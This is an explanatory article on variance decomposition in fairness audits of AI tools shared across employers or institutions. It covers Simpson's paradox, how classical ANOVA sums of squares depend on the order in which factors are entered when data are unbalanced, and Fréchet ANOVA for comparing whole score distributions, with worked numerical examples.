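# Variance decomposition in fairness audits: telling selection from real differences when data are pooled across deployments

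## Why can a system look fair in each deployment and unfair overall?

A fairness audit compares how a system treats demographic groups, such as women and men or Black and white defendants. When several organisations use the same AI system, variance decomposition separates the sources of a disparity in their combined data. Many employers may buy the same hiring tool, and hospitals, banks and courts may share a risk model, so an auditor can examine each user separately or pool the data. The two approaches can give opposite answers. A tool can select women and men at equal rates at every employer and still select men at a much higher rate overall. It can also favour women at one employer and men at another, yet show no overall difference. Decomposition methods try to estimate how much of a pooled disparity comes from where people applied and how much from unequal treatment there.

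### Parity, inside a deployment and across all of them

In this literature, a group is a set of people who share a value of a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. The examples below have two groups, 0 and 1. The system gives each person a numerical score, such as a predicted chance of doing well in the job. The decision to select or reject someone is usually made by comparing their score with a cut-off.

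Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires that the outcome not depend on the group. For yes-or-no decisions, this means that both groups have the same probability of a favourable decision, as in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023). *Federated Measurement of Demographic Disparities from Quantile Sketches* (Charpentier, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2026) applies the condition to scores and requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups, which is stricter. Suppose half of group 0 scores 40 and half scores 60, while half of group 1 scores 10 and half scores 90. A cut-off of 50 selects half of each group, but a cut-off of 70 selects half of group 1 and nobody from group 0.

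Parity is one of several fairness criteria, and a crude one, since it ignores whether the system picks the right people. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early paper on the subject, raised that objection. It also pointed out that parity for a group does not imply parity for subsets of the group, which matters more here because the applicants to a particular employer are such a subset.

A deployment is one place that uses the system and holds its own data, such as an employer or a hospital. Much of the relevant work comes from federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model without sharing their raw data. Papers in that field call a deployment a silo or a client. The within-deployment gap is the difference between groups inside one deployment, and the pooled gap is the difference between groups when data from all deployments are combined. *FedFACT* (2025), a method for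 training fair federated models, makes the same distinction between local and global fairness.

Now suppose two employers use the same tool. Employer A selects 60% of its applicants from each group, and employer B selects 20% from each group. Each group has 100 applicants in total, but the groups apply to the two employers in different proportions.

| | Group 0: applied | Group 0: selected | Group 1: applied | Group 1: selected |
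|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A (selects 60%) | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Employer B (selects 20%) | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Both together | 100 | 52 | 100 | 28 |

Neither employer has any gap. The pooled rates are 52% and 28%, a gap of 24 points.

The gap comes from selection into deployments, the process by which groups end up in different deployments in different proportions. The table does not show why 80 people from group 0 applied to A and only 20 from group 1 did. People in group 0 may live nearer, or a recruiter may have steered them there. The groups may also differ in the trait that the tool scores, and Charpentier and colleagues construct an example of this. The trait follows a bell curve with a lower mean in group 0 than in group 1. Everyone below zero goes to the first deployment, everyone above zero goes to the second, and the system accepts only those above zero. The first deployment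 then rejects everybody and the second accepts everybody, so each has perfect parity. If the means are one standard deviation below and above zero, the pooled acceptance rates are about 16% for group 0 and 84% for group 1.

Wang and colleagues prove that for any gap below 100 points, there are data with parity at every client and a pooled gap at least that large, and also data with pooled parity and a gap at least that large at every client. They add that no fixed weighted sum of the local gaps gives the pooled gap. For the two employers, both local gaps are zero, so any weighted sum of them is zero, but the pooled gap is not.

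### Gaps that pooling hides

Pooling can also hide gaps within each deployment. Suppose 50 applicants from each group apply to employer A and 50 to employer B. Employer A now selects 60% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, while employer B selects 20% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. Group 0 gets 30 + 10 = 40 places, and so does group 1. The pooled gap is zero, although each employer has a gap of 40 percentage points. *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) gives the extreme version, in which a loan model approves only men at one bank and only women at the other.

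Pooled data can show parity even when every employer favours the same group. In the first example, 80 applicants from group 0 apply to A and 20 to B, and 52 are selected. Suppose that 30 applicants from group 1 apply to A, which selects 80% of them, and 70 apply to B, which selects 40%, for a total of 24 + 28 = 52. Both employers favour group 1 by 20 percentage points, but the pooled selection rate is 52% for each group.

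Statisticians group all these cases under Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) describes broadly as an association that appears, vanishes or reverses when a population is divided into parts. The case with no local gaps but a pooled one is called Yule's association paradox. Gaps in the same direction that vanish on pooling match the numbers in Edward Simpson's 1951 paper, where a treatment raised recovery rates among both men and women, but the overall rates were the same with and without it. Opposite gaps that cancel fit only the broad description. The formal versions require either that the parts agree in direction or that the total fall outside the range of the parts, and zero lies between plus 40 and minus 40. Some auditors would call that averaging rather than a paradox, but the practical danger is the same.

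Simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, cited in the encyclopedia, put the probability of a reversal at 3% or less for tables drawn at random. This offers an auditor little reassurance, because applicants, patients and defendants do not reach institutions at random, and a composition effect can double or halve a gap without reversing it.

### What a composition effect needs

A composition effect is the part of a pooled gap that arises because the groups spread differently over deployments whose score levels differ. Both halves of that definition are necessary, and with two employers a line of algebra shows it. Let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be the shares of group 0 and group 1 that apply to A, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which A and B select everybody, whatever their group. Then

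pooled rate of group 0 = *s*₀*a* + (1 − *s*₀)*b* = *b* + *s*₀(*a* − *b*)

pooled rate of group 1 = *s*₁*a* + (1 − *s*₁)*b* = *b* + *s*₁(*a* − *b*)

pooled gap = (*s*₀ − *s*₁)(*a* − *b*)

In the running example, the gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.24. It disappears if both groups apply to A in the same proportion, which makes the first bracket zero, or if the employers are equally selective, which makes the second zero. Charpentier and colleagues prove the corresponding result for whole score distributions. If there is parity inside every silo, the pooled disparity disappears when both groups are spread across the silos in the same proportions, or when scores don't differ between silos.

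With three or more deployments, both conditions are still necessary for a gap but no longer guarantee one. Suppose three employers select 60%, 40% and 20% of their applicants, regardless of group. Group 0 sends them 40, 20 and 40 applicants, and group 1 sends 20, 60 and 20. Group 0 gets 24 + 8 + 8 = 40 places and group 1 gets 12 + 24 + 4 = 40, so the overall selection rates are equal despite the uneven allocation.

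An auditor who sees only local parity can bound the pooled gap, but only loosely. Each group's pooled rate must lie between its lowest and highest local rates, so with employers at 60% and 20%, the gap cannot exceed 40 points. Wang and colleagues offer a different bound, which needs no selection rates. For each deployment, they divide the ratio of group 0 to group 1 by the same ratio in the whole population and measure how far the result is from 1. The pooled gap is at most the largest local gap plus the largest such distance. At employer A, the ratio is 80 to 20 and the overall ratio is 1, so the distance is 3 and the bound is 300 points, although no gap can exceed 100. To guarantee a pooled gap below 5 points from perfect local parity, every deployment's ratio would have to be within 5% of the overall ratio. The bound is therefore useful for near-identical deployments, where few people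 would expect a large pooled gap anyway.

### Three things that "heterogeneity" can mean

A pooled gap can come from selection or from other kinds of differences. Much of the literature uses "heterogeneity" for all the other kinds, though the word covers at least three separate facts.

| What differs | A selects (group 0 / group 1) | B selects (group 0 / group 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The groups, inside each deployment | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% |
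| The levels, between deployments | 60% / 60% | 20% / 20% |
| The gaps, between deployments | 60% / 20% | 20% / 60% |

In the top row, the tool treats the groups differently, and in the same way in every deployment. The middle row shows level heterogeneity, where people of the same group fare better at A than at B. This may only mean that B has fewer vacancies. The bottom row shows gap heterogeneity, where the size or direction of the gap between groups differs across deployments. In this case, someone should look into what each employer is doing.

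If the gap differs between A and B, at least one group's selection rate must also differ between them. But selection rates can differ while the gap stays the same, as the middle row shows. A statistic that measures differences in selection rates between deployments will therefore be affected by both an employer with few vacancies and an employer that discriminates.

The papers use "heterogeneity" in different senses. Charpentier and colleagues use it both for the difference between the groups' score distributions in the pooled population and for shifts in scores across silos within one group. Wang and colleagues' "data heterogeneity coefficient" is the distance from 1 described above, so for demographic parity it measures unequal allocation, which is selection. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 121 papers, uses "data heterogeneity" for differences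 in dataset size, labels, features and demographic make-up.

### Why auditors pool, and what they can see

Small samples often prevent auditors from avoiding these hazards by analyzing each deployment separately. Suppose a tool selects 40% of both groups and an employer has ten applicants from each. The standard error of the observed gap is √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 10), about 22 points, so chance will often produce a gap as large as the one in the running example. With a thousand applicants per group, the standard error falls to about 2 points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that audits which compare an estimate with a fixed threshold, ignoring the estimate's uncertainty, may flag small groups for random fluctuations and miss real disparities in large ones. Rules on hiring make some allowance for small samples. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker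 Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance on the city's audit law, lets a bias audit combine several employers' data, even when they hire for different jobs.

The other reason to pool data is that some duties concern the population as a whole. A regulator may want to know how a lending model affects a country's borrowers, whichever bank they use. Hamman and Dutta see a case for considering fairness both across banks and within each one, because banks that train a model together may want it to be fair over all their customers, while each customer is subject to the model at one bank.

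However, raw data seldom leave the deployment where they were collected. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) describes a conflict between audits that need demographic data in one place and European data-protection law, which requires institutions to limit what they collect and use it only for stated purposes. Most institutions that run audits also lack complete demographic records, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), because they never asked, people declined to answer, or the records are inconsistent.

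Summary counts from each deployment are enough to calculate the pooled gap. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) split a dataset of online comments among 20 simulated auditors, who each estimated the parity gap of a language model that classified the comments. When the auditors held similar data, every local estimate was close to the true gap. As their data differed more in group make-up and in the rate of positive classifications, the local estimates became unreliable. Adding up the auditors' counts recovered the pooled gap exactly in both cases. Taking the median of the local estimates cannot replace this step, because it discards estimates from honest auditors with unusual populations.

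In the running example, employer A would report selecting 48 of 80 applicants from group 0 and 12 of 20 from group 1, and employer B would report selecting 4 of 20 and 16 of 80. Neither employer treats the groups differently, but the pooled selection rates are 52% and 28%. Two other employers that each selected 26 of 50 applicants from group 0 and 14 of 50 from group 1 would produce the same pooled totals, even though both treat the groups differently.

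An auditor who wants to know the cause therefore needs information from each deployment separately. Charpentier and colleagues ask each silo for its group counts and a short summary of its score distributions. They use these to split the pooled disparity into a term they attribute to selection and a term they attribute to heterogeneity. This is attractive because one round of reports would give both the size of the disparity and a diagnosis. Whether an auditor can identify the cause from any single split is harder to settle, and depends first on what such splits do in classical analysis of variance, where they come from.

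## How does classical analysis of variance split variation, and when is the split unique?

Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, divides the variation in a set of numbers into a part between groups and a part within them. The method goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) described it as separating the variance "ascribable to one group of causes" from the variance ascribable to others. If the data have only one grouping, the split is unique and the two parts always sum to the total variation. An auditor who pools deployments has two groupings, demographic group and deployment, and the result can depend on which one the auditor enters into the analysis first.

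### One grouping

Take the two employers from the running example and ignore demographic group for now. Count each selected applicant as 1 and each rejected applicant as 0, so that an average is a selection rate. Employer A selects 60 of its 100 applicants and B selects 20 of its 100, which makes 40% overall. Let *x* be one person's outcome, *d* the mean of that person's deployment and *m* the overall mean. Then

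*x* − *m* = (*d* − *m*) + (*x* − *d*)

Squaring both sides and adding up over all 200 people gives

sum of (*x* − *m*)² = sum of (*d* − *m*)² + sum of (*x* − *d*)² + 2 × sum of (*d* − *m*)(*x* − *d*)

The last term, called the cross term, is zero. Within one deployment, (*d* − *m*) is the same for everybody, so it multiplies the sum of the deviations (*x* − *d*), and deviations from a deployment's own mean sum to zero. At A, 60 people are 0.4 above the mean and 40 are 0.6 below it, so the deviations sum to 24 − 24 = 0. The total sum of squares therefore equals the between sum plus the within sum, which is called the sum-of-squares identity.

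| | Calculation | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Between deployments | 100 × 0.2² + 100 × 0.2² | 8 |
| Within A | 60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6² | 24 |
| Within B | 20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.2² | 16 |
| Total | 80 × 0.6² + 120 × 0.4² | 48 |

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any numbers, however they arose. But it depends on using means. Deviations from a median, for example, need not sum to zero, so the cross term can remain.

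Dividing everything by 200 gives the law of total variance, in which the overall variance equals the variance of the deployment means plus the average variance inside deployments. Here 0.24 = 0.04 + 0.20, so deployment accounts for a sixth of the variance. The share is only a sixth, even though the employers' selection rates differ by 40 points, because yes-or-no decisions vary a great deal among people at the same employer. Deployment could account for all of the variance only if each employer accepted everybody or nobody.

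### Testing whether the difference is real

Two employers with the same underlying selection rate would still show slightly different rates by chance, so the sum between deployments is almost never exactly zero. The F statistic compares it with the variation inside deployments. For *n* people in *k* deployments,

F = [between / (*k* − 1)] ÷ [within / (*n* − *k*)]

The divisors are degrees of freedom. Once the overall mean is known, only *k* − 1 of the deployment means can vary freely. If there are no real differences between deployments, F should be near 1. In the example it is (8 / 1) ÷ (40 / 198) = 39.6. By chance alone, it would exceed about 3.9 only one time in twenty. Fisher worked with half the natural logarithm of this ratio, and George Snedecor later named the ratio F after him.

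An auditor can run the same test by demographic group. The pooled rates are 52% and 28%, so the between-group sum of squares is 100 × 0.12² + 100 × 0.12² = 2.88, the within-group sum is 45.12, and F is 12.6. The pooled rates differ by far more than chance would explain, yet neither employer treats the groups differently. A one-way analysis by group cannot show this because it leaves out where each person applied.

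Unlike the identity, the F test assumes independent observations from bell-shaped distributions with equal variances, as Müller, Schuhmacher and Mateu (2022) explain in *ANOVA for Data in Metric Spaces, with Applications to Spatial Point Patterns*. Yes-or-no decisions are not bell-shaped, but the test still works in large samples if all deployments share the same distribution. Unequal variances are a bigger problem because they can raise or lower the false-alarm rate relative to its nominal level. Levene's test checks for them by running an ANOVA on each observation's distance from its group mean, although Müller and colleagues report that current practice is to use Welch's modified F test directly when in doubt. A large sample does not make observations independent. If many people apply to both employers, the pooled data contain less information than data from 200 separate applicants would.

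A significant result also doesn't mean that a difference is large. Fisher analysed 100 pods from each of 60 trees and found that the correlation in ovule failure rate between pods from the same tree was only 0.068, though it was more than eleven standard errors from zero.

### Variance components, and fixed or random deployments

The correlation among pods is an intraclass correlation, which Fisher showed is a share of variance. Suppose each number is the sum of a part shared by its whole class and a part of its own. The intraclass correlation is then the variance of the shared part divided by the total variance. The variances of the two parts are called variance components.

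An analyst estimates the common part by subtracting the contribution of sampling noise from the variance of the class means. The two employers' rates have a sample variance of (0.6 − 0.2)² / 2 = 0.08. The variance inside deployments is 40 / 198 = 0.202, so sampling noise adds 0.202 / 100 = 0.002 to the variance of the rates. Subtracting this leaves 0.078. The intraclass correlation is 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.202), or 0.28. This is higher than the earlier share of one sixth, mainly because calculating the sample variance of two rates involves dividing by one degree of freedom instead of by two.

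The subtraction can also give a negative number. In Fisher's data on soil bacteria, seven plates from the same sample differed more from each other than the four samples did. *Analysis of variance* (Gelman, 2005), a modern restatement of the method, sets negative estimates to zero.

Textbooks often tell analysts to decide first whether the deployments are "fixed" or "random" effects, but Gelman found five conflicting definitions of these terms. One calls an effect fixed if the data cover the whole population of interest, and another if the analyst cares about the particular units. If an analyst picks two employers from a vendor's long list of customers because both had drawn complaints, they are random under the first definition and fixed under the second. Gelman proposes a clearer distinction between the spread among the units in the data and the spread in the larger population they might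 represent. The calculations can be the same for both, but the uncertainty is very different.

With a thousand applicants at each of two employers, an audit could estimate their two rates, and therefore the spread between them, quite precisely, but it would still have almost no information about a third employer. If rates across employers follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, two rates of 60% and 20% give a 95% interval for the standard deviation that runs from 13 to about 900 percentage points, even though rates can only range from 0% to 100%. Audits of many deployments can estimate this standard deviation better, with the methods that medical researchers use to estimate variance when they combine trials.

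### Why the order matters with two groupings

Fisher designed multi-factor ANOVA for experiments in which the experimenter decides how many plots get each combination of treatments. Rothamsted Research's *Statistical Methods and Results* (1934), a summary of the agricultural station's work, describes the method as especially simple for equal numbers and in need of considerable modification for unequal ones. Auditors nearly always have unequal numbers because they don't control who applies where.

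The running example has four cells, one for each combination of group and employer. Since neither employer has a gap between groups, group and deployment together explain 8 of the total variation of 48, the same as deployment alone. If the auditor enters group first, 2.88 is attributed to group and the remaining 5.12 to deployment. If the auditor enters deployment first, all 8 is attributed to deployment and none to group.

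| Order of entry | Group | Deployment | Explained together | Within cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group first | 2.88 | 5.12 | 8 | 40 |
| Deployment first | 0 | 8 | 8 | 40 |

The ambiguity comes from the correlation between group and deployment. When each group and each employer has 100 applicants, this correlation equals the difference between the groups' shares applying to A, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. As shown earlier, the pooled gap is 0.6 times the 40-point difference between the employers. The group sum of squares is proportional to the square of that gap, so it is 0.6² × 8 = 2.88. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, it would be 0.2² × 8 = 0.32. If everyone in group 0 applied to A and everyone in group 1 to B, each factor would explain all 8 when entered first and nothing when entered second. No calculation on those data could separate them.

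That correlation is selection into deployments. Group and deployment share the 2.88 of variation because the groups applied to different places, and we cannot tell from the data which factor to attribute it to.

The order in which group and deployment enter the analysis makes no difference when the groups are present in the same proportions in every deployment, even if the cells differ in size. For example, if 80 people from each group applied to A and 20 from each to B, group and deployment would be uncorrelated. Composition effects disappear under the same condition, so the split between group and deployment is guaranteed to be unique only when there is no selection to account for.

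The order in which factors are entered can also change a conclusion. Hector, von Felten and Schmid (2010), in *Analysis of variance with unbalanced data*, reanalyse an invented dataset on the height of 11 organisms, which differed in initial size (small or large) and in whether their neighbours were removed. The total variation explained is the same in either order. When removal is entered first, it has a sum of squares of 35.3 and a p-value of 0.58, which suggests no effect. When it is entered after initial size, its sum of squares is 590.2 and its p-value is 0.051.

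### Sequential and adjusted sums of squares

Statistical software offers several ways of handling this, usually labeled Type I, II and III. Type I sums are sequential, as in the table above. They always add up, but the analyst has to choose an order. Type II adjusts each factor for the other, as if each had been entered last. Type III also adjusts for their interaction, which measures whether the effect of one factor depends on the other.

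Adjusted sums treat the factors alike but need not add up to the variation explained. In the running example, Type II gives 0 for group and 5.12 for deployment, so the shared 2.88 vanishes from the table. The opposite can happen too. Recall the two employers that both favour group 1 by 20 points while the pooled rates are equal. A selects 60% of 80 people from group 0 and 80% of 30 from group 1, and B selects 20% of 20 and 40% of 70. Everybody's overall rate is 52%, so the four cells together explain

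80 × 0.08² + 20 × 0.32² + 30 × 0.28² + 70 × 0.12² = 5.92

Group alone explains nothing, because the pooled gap is zero. Deployment alone explains 4.43, since A selects 72 of 110 applicants and B selects 32 of 90. Together they explain 5.92, so group adds 5.92 − 4.43 = 1.49 when it is entered second. The Type II terms are 1.49 for group and 5.92 for deployment, which add up to 7.41 because 1.49 is counted twice. An auditor who used sequential sums and entered group first would report a group term of zero, even though both employers favour the same group.

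An analysis of how the tool treats people within deployments therefore has to enter deployment first. Hector and colleagues likewise enter initial size first in their example, because they want to know what removing neighbours does to organisms of the same initial size. They also advise analysts to find out why the numbers are unequal before choosing a model, which is good advice for an audit too. If a recruiter steered the groups to different employers, adjusting for deployment removes the effect of that steering from the group term but doesn't establish whether the steering was acceptable.

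The deployment term measures level heterogeneity, which is how much acceptance rates differ between employers, rather than selection. If half of each group applied to each employer, there would be no selection and no pooled gap, but A would still accept 60% of its 100 applicants and B 20% of its 100, so the deployment term would still be 8. The sums of squares also have no sign, so a 24-point gap in favour of group 1 would give the same 2.88. Methods such as Kitagawa's, which demographers use to split differences in rates, work on the gap itself and keep its direction.

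### When the gap differs between deployments

Interaction is the term that corresponds to gap heterogeneity, and it can matter even in perfectly balanced data. Suppose 50 people from each group apply to each employer, and the outcome is now the tool's score, given as a percentage. The average scores are:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| Employer B | 15% | 25% | 20% |
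| Both | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The groups have the same overall average, so the group term is 0. The deployment term is 100 × 0.2² + 100 × 0.2² = 8, as before. If the effects of group and deployment added up, group 0 would average 40 + 60 − 40 = 60% at A. It averages 65%, and each of the other cells differs from its additive prediction by 5 points, so the interaction term is 200 × 0.05² = 0.5.

The pooled gap here is zero, even though each deployment has a 10-point gap, in opposite directions. The interaction term does reflect these gaps, but its sum of squares is only 0.5, which is easy to overlook next to the 8 for employer. The gaps are a quarter of the 40-point difference between employers, so squaring makes the interaction a sixteenth as large. It may also fail a significance test. If outcomes vary within cells as much as yes-or-no decisions at those rates would, F for the interaction is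 about 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, below the usual threshold of 3.9. An auditor who saw zero for group and a non-significant interaction could easily conclude that the tool was fair.

Gelman found interactions of this kind in seven polls from the week before the 1988 US presidential election. Ethnicity was by far the most important demographic factor in whether people preferred the Republican candidate, and state mattered too. When he added interactions, he found that the difference between African-American and other voters varied greatly from state to state.

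In a balanced design with an interaction, the terms are unique, but they still depend on how many people apply where. Keep the four averages in the table and let 80 people from each group apply to A and 20 to B. Group 0 now averages 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 15 = 55%, and group 1 averages 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 25 = 49%. The group term rises from 0 to 100 × 0.03² + 100 × 0.03² = 0.18, and the interaction falls from 0.5 to 0.32, although the tool has not changed. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper on genetics, made this objection to variance analysis in general. He drew two genotypes that respond differently to temperature but have the same average over the full range. There is no overall genetic effect, but if most of the population lives in the cold, the analysis will show a strong one. He argued that the results describe one population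 at one time, and that we can learn from them how causes work only if the causes' effects add up without interaction.

Type II and Type III also give different results in this example. Type II gives 0.18 for group because it gives more weight to A, where more people apply, while Type III gives 0 because it weights the two employers equally. Defenders of Type III like that the hypothesis it tests does not depend on sample sizes, and IBM's *Sum of Squares*, part of its statistics software documentation, lists Type III as the default. Smith and Cribbie (2014), in *Factorial ANOVA with unbalanced data*, recommend Type II for main effects. It has more power when there is no interaction, and they argue that no average effect means much when the interaction is large. They cite an example of a drug trial at four medical centres, one of them a third the size of the others, in which discarding the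 small centre's data increased the power of Type III. An audit with a few tiny deployments would have the same problem. Their argument about large interactions also applies here, since neither an average gap of 6 points nor one of zero describes what happens at A or at B.

### Shares of variance are not shares of blame

Fisher's phrase about "causes" can lead people to read an ANOVA table as a division of responsibility. In Lewontin's example, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour when hiring, and the people they turn away earn less. An analysis of variance would attribute the difference in income to genes, as heritability of economic success. An audit that enters group first similarly attributes to the group term differences that arose because someone sent the groups to different employers.

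The size of a term is also a poor guide to what to do about it. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, imagines plants grown with three fertilizers and three breeds, where fertilizer has a sum of squares of 5,400 and breed only 150. Yet switching every plant to the best breed would add 5 units of height on average, while a modest shift towards the most expensive fertilizer would add 3. Which change is better depends on the options the farmer has. In the running example, spreading both groups evenly over the employers would remove the whole 24-point gap but leave the deployment term unchanged.

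All of these sums also compare only averages. In the earlier example, one group has scores of 40 and 60 and the other has scores of 10 and 90. Both groups average 50, so the sum of squares between them is zero. To detect the difference in spread, an auditor has to compare whole distributions, using the Fréchet variance (an average squared distance from a central object) in place of the ordinary variance.

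## How is analysis of variance extended to distributions and other objects?

To compare whole score distributions, statisticians treat each one as a single observation. They then measure the distances between observations instead of using subtraction, as they would in classical analysis of variance.

He, Chen and Chen (2026), in *The Fréchet correlation coefficient for heterogeneous random objects*, use data from Washington's bike-sharing scheme to show that averages and totals can miss differences in distribution. Whether a day is a working day explains almost none of the variation in total rentals, but much more of the variation in how rentals are spread over the day, because working days have commuter peaks in the morning and evening and other days peak around noon.

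### Distance in place of subtraction

A metric space is a set of objects with a distance between every two of them. The distance is zero only between an object and itself, is the same in both directions, and is never greater than the total distance through a third object. The objects can be numbers, score distributions, networks or brain scans.

The ordinary mean of some numbers is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. In 1948 Maurice Fréchet used this property to define a mean for any metric space. The Fréchet mean is the object with the smallest average squared distance to the observations, and the Fréchet variance is that minimum average squared distance. For ordinary numbers, these are the usual mean and variance.

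The Wasserstein distance, W2, is a common distance between score distributions. For single-number scores, its square is the average squared difference between the two distributions' quantile functions. A quantile function gives the score below which a share *u* of people fall, for each *u* between 0 and 1. In effect, we rank the people in each deployment by score and compare those at the same rank.

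Take two shops that use the same hiring tool. At shop 1, half the applicants score 40 and half score 60. At shop 2, half score 10 and half score 90. The lower halves differ by 30 points and so do the upper halves, so

W2² = ½ × 30² + ½ × 30² = 900, and W2 = 30

Dubey and Müller (2017), in *Fréchet Analysis of Variance for Random Objects*, prove that the quantile function of the Fréchet mean under this distance is the average of the individual quantile functions. Here the lower half of the Fréchet mean scores (40 + 10) / 2 = 25 and the upper half scores (60 + 90) / 2 = 75. Each shop differs from the Fréchet mean by 15 points at every rank, so the Fréchet variance is 15² = 225, even though both shops average 50.

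Distances have no sign, so a test based on them can show that two groups' scores differ but not which group the tool favours. Fout and Fosdick (2023), in *Fréchet Covariance and MANOVA Tests for Random Objects in Multiple Metric Spaces*, point out more generally that metric spaces have no direction, so one object can't be said to increase as another does. An auditor has to examine the distributions themselves to find out which group gains.

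Effects also cannot always be added. In a two-way analysis of variance, the additive prediction for a cell is the group's mean plus the deployment's mean minus the overall mean. Suppose there are two groups, 0 and 1, and two deployments, at employers A and B. In three of the four cells, half the people score 45 and half score 55, but in group 1 at B, half score 5 and half score 95. Averaging quantile functions gives 45 and 55 for group 0, 45 and 55 for employer A, and 35 and 65 overall. The additive prediction for group 0 at A is then 45 + 45 − 35 = 55 for the lower half and 55 + 55 − 65 = 45 for the upper half, which is not a valid distribution because the lower half would score more than the upper half.

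*Additive Fréchet Regression for Random Objects* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding numbers instead of objects. For every candidate object, the method predicts the average squared distance to the data as a sum of separate effects, then picks the candidate with the smallest predicted value. The result is always a valid distribution, but it can no longer be separated into a group effect and a deployment effect.

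### The Dubey–Müller test

Dubey and Müller's test, also known as Fréchet ANOVA, compares two or more groups of objects. For an auditor, the groups could be shops and banks, with one score distribution per deployment. We can add two banks to the example, with scores 10 points higher than the shops'.

| | Lower half | Upper half | Squared distance from the mean of its kind | Squared distance from the overall mean |
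|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | 40 | 60 | 225 | 250 |
| Shop 2 | 10 | 90 | 225 | 250 |
| Bank 1 | 50 | 70 | 225 | 250 |
| Bank 2 | 20 | 100 | 225 | 250 |
| Average | 30 | 80 | 225 | 250 |

The component for different means, *F*, is the overall Fréchet variance minus the average Fréchet variance within kinds, or 250 − 225 = 25. The means give the same value, because the shops' mean (25 and 75) and the banks' mean (35 and 85) each lie 5 points from the overall mean at every rank, and 5² = 25. The kind of business explains 25 / 250, or 10%, of the Fréchet variance, a share that He and colleagues call the Fréchet correlation coefficient.

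The other component compares the Fréchet variances of the two kinds of deployment. Here both are 225, so the component is zero. A kind's Fréchet variance measures how much its deployments differ from one another, not how much people differ within a deployment. If every bank had the same distribution of scores, the banks' Fréchet variance would be zero, even if that distribution were very wide.

For two kinds, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ deployments and *n* in all, the general formula reduces to

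T = (*V*₁ − *V*₂)² / (σ₁²/*n*₁ + σ₂²/*n*₂) + *nF*² / (λ₁²σ₁² + λ₂²σ₂²)

*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the Fréchet variances, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the squared distances used to compute them, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the shares of deployments of each kind. The first term is the squared difference between the Fréchet variances, divided by its squared standard error. If the kinds do not really differ, then in large samples this term follows a chi-square distribution and the second term approaches zero. With *k* kinds, T therefore has a chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, and for two kinds it exceeds 3.84 by chance 5% of the time. If either the Fréchet means or the Fréchet variances really differ, the chance that the test detects the difference approaches 100% as deployments are added.

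The test requires independent observations, Fréchet means that exist and are unique, and a space that is bounded and not too complex. Normally distributed data and equal variances are not required. Distributions of single-number scores on a fixed scale meet the conditions on the space, as do correlation matrices and networks of a fixed size.

Dubey and Müller simulated two groups of 100 distributions, all with the same bell shape but with randomly drawn centres. When the groups differed in their average centre, their test did about as well as one rival and better than another, but worse than an energy test, which is based on pairwise distances. When the groups differed in how much the centres varied, their test did better than all three. The chi-square threshold was unreliable for small groups, and they recommend setting it by resampling the data.

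They also applied the test to ages at death in 31 countries from 1960 to 2009, with one distribution per country and year. The Fréchet standard deviation, which measures how much the countries differed, peaked for both sexes in the mid-1990s. They then compared 11 countries that had gone through the end of Communist rule with the other 20. The difference was significant for most years from 1990 to 1995, for both men and women. They chose this split after seeing the peak, so the p-values are weaker evidence than they look. However, among the other 20 countries the variation simply declined over the period.

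### Small shifts and newer tests

Because the second term contains the square of *F*, which is itself a squared distance, the test is weak against small shifts. Take 100 shops and 100 banks whose score distributions all have the same shape. Within each kind, the centres follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the banks' centres are on average 0.5 higher. Each kind's mean is then 0.25 from the overall mean, so *F* = 0.0625. The squared distances have a variance of 2, so the second term is about

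200 × 0.0625² / (0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2) = 0.78

This is far below the threshold of 3.84. A classical ANOVA on the 200 average scores would give about 200 × 0.0625 / 1 = 12.5, which is above the same threshold. If the shift were half as large, the classical statistic would fall to a quarter of its value and the Fréchet term to a sixteenth.

Escobar and Harezlak (2025), in *A Riemannian Generalization of Wilks' Lambda for Testing Differences Among Brain Connectomes*, studied brain-connectivity data from projects that used different scanners and several sites. In some comparisons, Fréchet ANOVA did not detect a systematic difference for which there was strong indirect evidence. Their own test detected it because its statistic grows with the square of the shift, while the Fréchet ANOVA statistic grows with the fourth power. However, their test works only for one type of matrix and ignores differences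 in variance.

For score distributions, a simpler remedy is to test the two terms separately, as Müller and colleagues do. They find the scaling of the second term hard to explain and see little reason to add it to the first. Squaring positive numbers does not change their order, so if an analyst compares the second term only with its own values under random relabelling, squaring it does not change the test's result. The loss of power comes from adding this term to a much noisier one.

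The test by He and colleagues also compares only means. It multiplies the number of observations by the explained share of Fréchet variance, and it allows the kinds to differ in variance. An auditor could use it to show that banks and shops score people differently on average, even if banks also vary more among themselves. A significant result from Fréchet ANOVA could reflect a difference in either means or variances.

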